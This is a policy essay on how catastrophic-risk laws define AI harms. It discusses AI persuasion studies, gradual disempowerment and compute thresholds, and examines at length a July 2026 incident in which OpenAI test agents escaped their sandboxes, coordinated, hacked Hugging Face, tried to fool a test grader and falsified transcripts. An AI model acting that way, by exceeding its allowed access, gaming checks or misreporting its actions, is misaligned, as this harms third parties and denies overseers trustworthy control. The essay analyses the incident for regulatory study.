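Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, although the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI in that round still beat them by 4.1 points.

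The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When restricted, the AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 in each conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved.

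Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was wrong. Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were much less accurate. An AI that persuades by making many claims could therefore leave people better or worse informed, depending on the model and its instructions.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The bonus was small, however, and participants had only just received it.

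Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, five to ten months after they took part. Among those who replied about their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second decision about donating.

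### From a conversation to an election

These experiments show that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in text conversations that people have agreed to have. The effect on a whole society also depends on how many people have such conversations, who runs the models, what else those people hear, and whether the other side has the same tools. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the amount of content people see tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each piece, so reach can matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

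An example with invented numbers shows how much reach matters. In a country with ten million voters, a campaign gets 1% of them to finish a conversation with its chatbot, and 2% of those people switch sides. That is 2,000 voters, and because each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the margin moves by 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. Very few national elections are that close. If 60% of voters instead already use the same general-purpose assistant, and its slight lean towards one candidate also leads 2% of them to switch, the margin moves by 240,000 votes, or 2.4 points, which would decide quite a few elections.

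The second case is more worrying. It requires a developer, or someone with influence over one, to bias a product that people already trust. Journalists and rival parties could question the same assistant and might notice the bias, but this would protect voters only if they noticed it before the vote.

Research on actual elections has found much less AI disinformation than people feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as when campaigns used AI to translate a speech. In the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply.

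Simon, Altay and Mercier made a similar argument in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), before most of those elections took place. They pointed out that there was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, and that most of it reached a small group of people who were looking for it. They concluded that making it more realistic or more personal would change little.

The experiments weaken this argument in one respect, because a chatbot, unlike another fake article, can answer objections. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it. The sceptics may well be right about personalisation, because the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes rather than from tailoring them to the listener.

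The election studies also miss some disinformation. A collection of known deepfakes excludes private conversations and any deepfakes that nobody detected, and it mostly reflects the tools of 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which few people were doing when the sceptics wrote. So the evidence from elections is a good reason to doubt that deepfakes have already changed many results, but a weaker reason to be confident about what persuasive chatbots will do.

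None of this evidence comes close to showing the pandemic-scale harm that a catastrophic-risk statute would address. If disinformation and similar harms do lead to a disaster, it is more likely to be through the slow, combined effect of many changes.

### Catastrophes without a single event

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the most developed account of how gradual harms might lead to catastrophe. On what she calls the decisive view, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord holds this view explicitly and sets aside any "combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative view, on which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate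 change, where individually minor emissions add up to a serious problem.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public discussion nearly impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into critical networks, and surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that have lost the public's trust can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

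The cyberattack that triggers the catastrophe in this story would satisfy California's definition if a model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. But on Kasirzadeh's account, a healthier society would have survived the blackout. Even a developer that tested its models very carefully for cyberattacks could contribute to the catastrophe by adding to the distrust and unemployment that made the attack so destructive, and the definition doesn't cover that contribution.

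Chin explains why ordinary risk assessment misses harms that build up gradually. Most risk assessment looks for a dangerous ability that leads directly to an attack and its victims. But in a complicated and tightly connected system, small failures can interact and cause the whole system to collapse, even when each part seems to work as intended. Chin also distinguishes direct effects from second-order effects, which analysts often neglect. For example, if automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political breakdown, the breakdown is a second-order effect.

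One objection to the accumulative view is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example only partly supports her, because supply chains recovered and the connections that spread the virus also allowed countries to share vaccines.

A more serious objection is that nobody can track so many small disruptions or predict what they add up to. Kasirzadeh calls this complexity an advantage, because admitting it leads to better monitoring. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would work. She leaves open how to set the critical thresholds and which warning signs would show that a society was near one. A legislator would need both answers before turning the idea into a legal duty.

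*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger. It starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and a company needs workers who will turn up and customers who can pay. As AI takes over people's work, these institutions need people less and have less reason to serve their interests.

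The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that make money with few employees can spend some of it on lobbying for favorable laws and on media that make those laws popular. People could still vote, but their votes would count for less if officials depended on AI systems for information and on a handful of AI companies for tax revenue. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling, as long as each company or ministry adopts the cheaper and better system because its rivals are doing so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, and that this could amount to an existential catastrophe.

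The argument is strongest on incentives, because refusing to automate is costly for any single firm or country. Its claim that people would fail to notice is weaker. Voters who lost their jobs and influence would have a strong motive to resist while they still had legal power, and AI could also help them organise and monitor officials. Countries with universal suffrage support many people who do no paid work, including children and pensioners, partly because other voters care about them. But these countries still need workers, so they may not be a good guide to what would happen if workers were no longer needed.

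Gradual disempowerment is nearly impossible to write into a definition like California's. There may be no single day on which it happens, so a developer would have nothing to report within 15 days. The mildest version also leaves everyone well fed and damages no property.

### Concentration of power

Disempowerment could also benefit a company or government that controlled the most capable systems. Such an actor might gain enough power that elections, courts and competitors could no longer constrain it. Experts in the Delphi study ranked this risk close to weapons and cyberattacks.

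Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. If only rich actors can afford the best models, they gain an advantage. If everyone has access, the advantage passes to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists against better-funded opponents, so more capable models don't necessarily concentrate power.

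American catastrophic-risk laws are poorly suited to preventing mass disinformation and other gradual harms. California requires large developers to assess the risks of their own models. This makes sense when the danger is that someone outside the company will misuse them, but a developer is unlikely to report that its own influence is the main risk.

The definition also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion matters mainly when an autonomous system causes deaths or damage in a lawful military operation. Suppose instead that a president used emergency powers that the courts had upheld to have AI systems read the messages of every opposition politician. The exclusion would apply, but the programme wouldn't be a catastrophic risk even if a court later ruled it unlawful, because surveillance isn't on the list of conduct and doesn't cause deaths.

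California had little choice about this exclusion, since a state generally can't regulate the federal government. Congress can, but the FRONTIER Act keeps the same exclusion. Its supporters could say that the constitution, surveillance law and military law already govern federal agencies, and that a statute about AI developers is the wrong place to change those laws. That is a fair answer if those laws are adequate, but many of their protections depend on a government needing thousands of people to carry out its orders, some of whom will refuse or talk to the press. An agency that replaced those people with AI would remove that protection without breaking any law.

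### Counting linked events together

The smallest change would be to count related events together. California's July 2025 draft did this with the words "scheme, or course of conduct", and the state's criminal law already combines small thefts into a large one when they are part of a single plan. The change would cover an AI agent that defrauded a thousand people one at a time. It would also remove an incentive to argue about where one incident ends and the next begins.

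Restoring those words would do little to address disinformation, though. An influence campaign may be a single scheme, but it wouldn't cause 51 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and manipulation would still be missing from the list. The disruptions Kasirzadeh describes and the incentives Kulveit describes don't involve a scheme.

A legislature could instead count all the harm from one model together. This would capture a flaw that harms each user only slightly. If a model gave 300 million users bad financial advice that cost each of them $4, the total would be $1.2 billion. But almost any product with that many users causes losses that large somehow, so the threshold would end up measuring popularity. It would also ignore savings, and this model might have saved the same users ten times what it cost them. A narrower rule could count losses together only if they came from the same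 identifiable defect. That would be more defensible, but it would resemble ordinary product liability more than a law about catastrophes.

### Watching indicators instead of incidents

Another approach is to monitor for gradual harm instead of waiting for an incident. Kasirzadeh wants centralised oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies might track how many voters get political information mainly from one company's model, how often such models make false claims, or how many government decisions are made without human review.

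The EU has taken a few steps in this direction. The European Commission's Code treats the number of people using a model as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks, according to a recital in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the same text. These provisions at least reflect that a model can become more dangerous because more people rely on it, even if its abilities stay the same.

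Indicators allow people to act early, and publishing them is less disruptive than suspending a model, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose the share of voters who rely on one chatbot for political news rises from 10% to 40%. That could be dangerous if the chatbot is biased, or an improvement if it is more accurate than what those voters read before. Most financial regulators failed to foresee the 2008 crisis despite having decades of data on debt and bank capital, and nobody has comparable data on how much distrust a democracy can survive.

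A low-quality indicator is tolerable if it leads only to an inquiry or a published explanation. It would be a poor reason to withdraw a product, especially when the indicator concerns political speech and the official in charge belongs to one of the parties. Monitoring could become a threat if it required the government to read people's conversations with chatbots. Requiring developers to report aggregate figures, which independent researchers could check, would avoid most of that problem. In the United States, this requirement would also have to survive the kind of legal challenge that social media companies have already won.

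Persuasion is the easiest of these to measure. A regulator could ask developers to run smaller experiments like Hackenburg's and report both how much attitudes changed and how accurate the model's claims were. The full set of experiments took seven months, which is too long to repeat for every release. A shorter test could still show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one and whether it achieves this by making things up.

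### Leaving these harms to other laws

The remaining option is to keep catastrophic-risk statutes narrow and rely on election, competition and labour law to address gradual harms. Those fields already have definitions, specialised agencies and experienced courts. California sends reports of critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which is a sensible place to report a stolen model or a chemical attack but has no obvious expertise in political advertising or wages.

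In January 2024 a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under rules against disguising the origin of a call. It did not have to show that the calls threatened democracy or estimate how many people had stayed home. But the rule applied because he had used telephones and faked the number. It would not have covered the same message delivered by an AI assistant that voters talked to every day.

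Competition law has a similar limit. It can stop two leading developers from merging, which would probably also make political influence less concentrated. But a company can become powerful by having the best model, which is generally legal in the United States. Labour law mostly protects people in their jobs and does less for people when there are no jobs. Each field deals with one part of the problem, but Kasirzadeh fears the interaction between the parts. For example, an election regulator will not consider whether unemployment has made voters easier to manipulate.

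That gap is a reason for a legislature to ask an existing body to publish a regular assessment of these harms together. But it doesn't strongly support calling them all catastrophic risks in a statute that specifies what developers must test, because no test of a model can show whether a country is becoming ungovernable.

In the United States, leaving manipulation off the federal list might help states that want to regulate it. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause concerns catastrophic risk, so if federal law doesn't treat manipulation as a catastrophic risk, a state could argue that the clause doesn't cover its rules on persuasive chatbots.

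## Loss of control as a harm to be prevented

An engineered virus or an attack on a power grid harms people, but an AI system can escape its developer's control without hurting anyone. Most lists of catastrophic harms still include loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which gave lawmakers a real case to check their definitions against.

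### A harm, a cause or a warning

Some people think it would be a catastrophe in itself for humanity to permanently lose control of the systems that run its economies and armies, even if those systems treated everyone well. Others care about loss of control because of the harm it could lead to, such as an agent that keeps emptying bank accounts because nobody can stop it. An engineer who discovers that an agent left its test environment overnight may also see that as a warning, even if the agent did nothing harmful.

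A drafter has to decide which kinds of loss of control to cover, because they need different thresholds. A minimum number of deaths makes sense for an AI agent that attacks banks or hospitals. But it would exclude a permanent loss of control over peaceful systems, and it would be far too high for an incident that serves only as a warning.

The texts now in force or under discussion treat loss of control differently. The table includes the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

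| Text | What counts | Must anyone be hurt? | Does a brief lapse count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | A model evades the control of its developer or user | No, but there must be a risk of harm above the severity threshold | Yes, if it could do that much harm |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, at least one death or bodily injury | Yes |
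| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Unclear |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | Yes |

The bill's definition is very broad. A chatbot that flatters a customer to get a better rating is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining access to the model's own weights, but it introduces them with "including", so they don't limit the definition.

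People can therefore agree on all the facts of an event and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control. DW, the German broadcaster, said that OpenAI had lost control in the July breach. OpenAI had not lost control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because it stopped the agents once it noticed them.

Grading the events would avoid some of this confusion. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed grading loss of control by its severity and duration. The lowest grade is a "deviation", which does limited damage. "Bounded" loss of control is far more damaging, but people could still end it, while "strict" loss of control is permanent.

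A scale like this should rate the reversibility of the damage separately from the reversibility of the loss of control. An agent might delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records and then obey the first instruction to stop. The hospital would regain control of the agent within a minute but never recover the records. Another agent might copy itself onto thousands of computers and do nothing else. That would cause almost no damage at first, but it would worry most specialists more.

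### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. It relied on sandboxes, isolated computing environments, to keep the models off the internet.

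On 8 July agents reached the internet anyway. They also began leaving messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to risk failing their own tasks, or to end their runs early, so that the rest could learn from the result.

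About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly on 11 and 12 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed a problem only on 19 July, after agents had attacked its own research systems. It connected the two attacks the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

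OpenAI reports that the breach did not affect its customers' data. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and there seems to be no public estimate of the cost.

The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents had obtained their flags. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted the flags that first evening and passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a grader to disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

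Other developers had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. By 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu was citing "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass his bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### What is disputed

Accounts differ on what the agents sought from Hugging Face. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The researchers examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 expressed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. The grader was the main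 motive for about 60 agents, and the solutions were the main motive for about 30.

Hugging Face suffered the same breach whatever the agent's motive, but the motive matters for assessing loss of control. An agent that studies how its overseers judge it so that it can deceive them is closer to what people fear from more capable systems than one that steals answers to cheat on a test.

Fortune also suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts complicate this. In their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. At least one judged it malicious and stayed out, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on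 the message board for several hours joined the attack.

The third dispute is about records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the agents' logs affected what its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them, although all looked like small, obvious tests. Perhaps the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received.

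Both accounts agree that the agents were mostly trying to deceive software. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The worst example was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They admit they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

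### Would the rules have covered it?

The breach involved two kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The harm was far below 50 casualties and almost certainly far below $1 billion, but the definition concerns the risk of such harm. After July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a much more damaging attack of the same kind was unforeseeable.

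The text in AGORA's copy requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. The breach should therefore at least have affected OpenAI's next summary, assuming the research model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

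SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report within 15 days. Three of them require actual harm: a theft of model weights that injures someone, a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A press release from the California State Senate lists "loss of model control" among the reportable incidents without mentioning injury, which makes the law sound stricter than it is.

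The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the breach qualifies depends on how one interprets the evidence about the agents' records. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a test's grader, which is not a control or a monitor, and that escaping from a sandbox through a software flaw isn't deception. An official could reply that developers read transcripts to find out what their agents did, so falsifying transcripts subverts monitoring, whoever the agents meant to fool. The official's reading seems better, but a court might not accept it.

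The fourth kind also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion shouldn't have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym is designed to elicit attacks on a target program, not to make agents falsify their own logs.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of private data might qualify, depending on whose data it was. The Code of Practice covers such a theft more clearly, since it gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

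It is unclear how much of the attack the duty covers, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on a model that was never for sale. OpenAI could argue that the duty applied to a small part of the attack at most, and a regulator could argue that the whole attack was one incident.

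**The AI Kill Switch Act.** The breach would count as a "covered incident" under this bill on more than one ground, based on conduct alone. The definition includes a loss-of-control scenario and concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism, neither of which requires any damage. A separate category covers unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

However, the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a structured test. Supporters of the bill could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, and that the environment was no longer controlled, as the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a serious argument that it didn't need to report anything. The bill also covers only companies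 that make "such technology" available to third parties, and OpenAI did not offer the research model to anyone.

The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its authors can't have had the intrusion in mind. Ten days later, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026), they cited the intrusion as an example of the risks the bill was meant to address.

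Some exclusion for testing is necessary. If developers had to report every time they deliberately got a model to misbehave in an isolated test environment, they may stop looking for misbehaviour. But the bill's exclusion is too broad, because an agent could leave the test environment, attack a hospital and arguably still be "in testing". California's wording is narrower and excludes only the behaviour that a test was designed to elicit.

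The clearest duties come from the EU Code, if it covers the research model, and from California's requirement to assess internal risks. It is arguable whether California's reporting duty applies, and the federal bill might well not have covered the case. The laws mainly cover injuries, large losses and products on sale. But developers run their most capable models internally before selling them, often with safeguards off, and the first signs of trouble are likely to appear during that internal use.

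No regulator or developer seems to have said publicly whether the breach met any of these definitions. Outsiders may not find out from California, because the state exempts incident reports from its public records law. It will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027.

### A warning shot or bad engineering?

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

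The case for treating the attack as evidence of a path to irreversible loss of control rests on how the agents behaved. Without being told to organise, they divided up the work, built shared tools and kept going for days. Many worked to increase the group's general abilities, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. They rarely stopped when they recognised that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents more often probed systems outside the task and engaged in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. If developers keep rewarding persistence and cooperation, more capable agents might do the same things and be much harder to stop.

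Others see a failure of supervision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The sequence of events supports this view. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, and the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the message board was.

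The test was also badly suited to persistent agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the result as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and contact between agents together. In its early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents far less likely to attack outside systems, in some cases more than 100 times less likely.

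The word "outlier" is hard to reconcile with the company's own findings, though. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and similar behaviour was increasing during training, so at most the combination was unusual. The outside investigation can't settle the matter, because its terms excluded the questions of whether the breach was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

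The two explanations are compatible. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends) as of security. Better supervision would probably have prevented the attack, but that supervision was necessary only because the agents would carry one out if nothing stopped them.

The breach is good evidence that agents can coordinate an attack and that a leading developer can fail to notice for 11 days after they reach the internet. It is much weaker evidence that agents would resist people who tried to regain control. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents simply noted that their credentials no longer worked, or waited for the service to come back. Many had volunteered to end their own runs, which doesn't suggest a strong drive to survive. But they volunteered for the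 benefit of the group, so their willingness to stop is not entirely reassuring.

### Why the worst case has no precedent

People regained control in every recorded incident. This would be true even if irreversible loss of control were a real danger, because there might be no regulator left to report such a case. A definition based on past cases will therefore describe incidents that people can recover from.

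A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If people had regained control in all of 20 independent, similar incidents, the chance of an irreversible outcome in each could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Future incidents will differ from past ones because they will involve more capable models.

No past event shows what permanent loss of control over AI would look like, how quickly it would happen or whether people would recognise it at the time. This problem is milder for biological weapons because, although nobody has seen an AI-assisted pandemic, historians and doctors know what a pandemic is.

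A drafter can instead define the worst case by what people would no longer be able to do. A developer has the means to recover if it can find every running copy of a model, trust its records of what the model did, and shut the model down without its cooperation. Engineers can test each of these abilities today. OpenAI could shut its agents down in July, but it did not know for more than a week that it needed to, and some of its records contained false entries. A rule that treated the loss of any one of these abilities as serious would have applied to the breach without requiring anyone to judge how close it came to causing a disaster.

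However, such a rule would also cover ordinary failures. A company that loses track of one copy of a model on an old server has lost one of the three abilities, usually only because somebody was careless.

### What near-miss reports would add

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to NASA, and regulators generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly. Investigators can then learn from thousands of small mistakes instead of waiting for crashes.

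OpenAI had at least three near misses before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. California's law required OpenAI to report them only if they fell under its clause on deception, which is doubtful. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report loss of control even without an injury might have covered them. To file a report in June, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and why it mattered, which the people who handled the July response seem not to have known. The report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since the state might have filed it and done nothing.

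Reports would also preserve evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in July, it cleared the message board, and the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before then. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act would preserve forensic records so that people can learn from failures, but the bill would require a company to preserve them only after the government has found that a covered incident occurred and issued an order. By then, routine clean-up may have destroyed them.

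METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes too. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. California's annual summaries will probably be of little use for this, because a count of incidents doesn't show another developer which mistake to avoid.

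The hardest part is deciding what counts as a near miss. Cheating on tests is common in current models, and OpenAI reviewed millions of agents' runs after the breach. If the company had to report every attempt to probe a system outside the task, officials would receive more reports than they could read. A workable rule might require a report when an agent reaches another organisation's systems without permission, tampers with monitoring or shutdown controls, or operates outside its limits for more than a day before anyone notices. The one-day limit is arbitrary, but officials could adjust it once they saw how many reports arrived.

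Companies will also report less if reports lead to punishment. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing, as they drafted, that a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. Developers would be even more reluctant if a near-miss report could trigger an order to suspend a model. Confidential reports with light consequences would produce more information, but they would also let a careless company hide its record from the public. One compromise would be to keep the first report confidential and publish the findings once the developer had fixed the problem or a fixed deadline had passed, so that it couldn't delay publication indefinitely by leaving the problem unfixed.

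## Using computing power and test results to stand in for future harm

Even a prompt near-miss report comes after a system has done something it shouldn't have. To act earlier, lawmakers and developers need something to measure while the harm is still hypothetical. They mostly use the amount of computation that went into a model or its test results.

### From training compute to harm

Both measures depend on a chain of inference that loses information at each step. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, a more capable model may give an attacker more uplift, and more uplift may lead to more harm.

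Two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in ability because one developer had better data or methods. A capable model also doesn't necessarily provide much uplift. For example, novices with access to OpenAI's o3 were no more likely to finish the main laboratory tasks than novices without it, even though o3 scored highly on the virology test. The harm from a given amount of uplift depends on how many people attempt an attack and how good the defences are.

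These losses compound quickly. Suppose the correlation were 0.8 between compute and capability, between capability and uplift, and between uplift and harm, which would be very high for this field, and that nothing else connected them. Under simple statistical assumptions, the correlation between compute and harm would be about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in harm.

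The measures closer to harm are more informative, but they take longer to obtain. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use. It can test the model's abilities only once the model exists, and a proper uplift trial takes months.

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (10 trillion trillion operations). California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A common estimate of the computing power used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below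 California's.

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because they are simple. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that officials can easily verify a compute threshold and apply it uniformly to all developers. A threshold also lets officials intervene before anyone has built the model.

Wang and colleagues would still prefer to regulate what people do with AI and what results from it. A general-purpose model can write children's stories or legal documents. These uses share little except the model's technical features, such as its size, which reveal little about how dangerous any one use is. A compute threshold can therefore miss a misinformation bot that needs little computation and include a harmless climate model that needs a lot. The European and Californian laws would also miss the bot, but they are less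 likely to cover the climate model because both also require a model to be general-purpose.

Efficiency gains make the first kind of error more common over time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce this year, and better methods cut that requirement by two thirds every year. After two years it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and after three years about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will also exceed both thresholds. American export controls on "high-performance computers" had the same problem in the 1990s.

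Thresholds based on computation can also miss capabilities that a model gains after its main training run. California counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust an existing model, but a small amount of well-chosen training can greatly change what the model can do. Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses when it answers a question, even though models get further in cyberattacks if they can work for longer. On one simulated network, letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

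Developers may also design around a fixed compute threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP or build several smaller models that work together. Wang and colleagues compare this to European rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Some seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which can produce similar traits and may be no safer.

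Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort, if rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the threshold's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Catastrophic misuse is a good candidate, since preventing a pandemic is far better than punishing someone after it. Even then, compute is much better suited to deciding who has to run tests than to deciding which models are dangerous. Testing a harmless model wastes some time and money, but it is a more serious error to exempt a small model that has a dangerous ability. The EU partly guards against this by allowing the Commission to designate models below its threshold.

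### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation it took to train. Anthropic's first policy combined the two measures by requiring the company to test for dangerous abilities each time its training compute grew fourfold, according to *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024).

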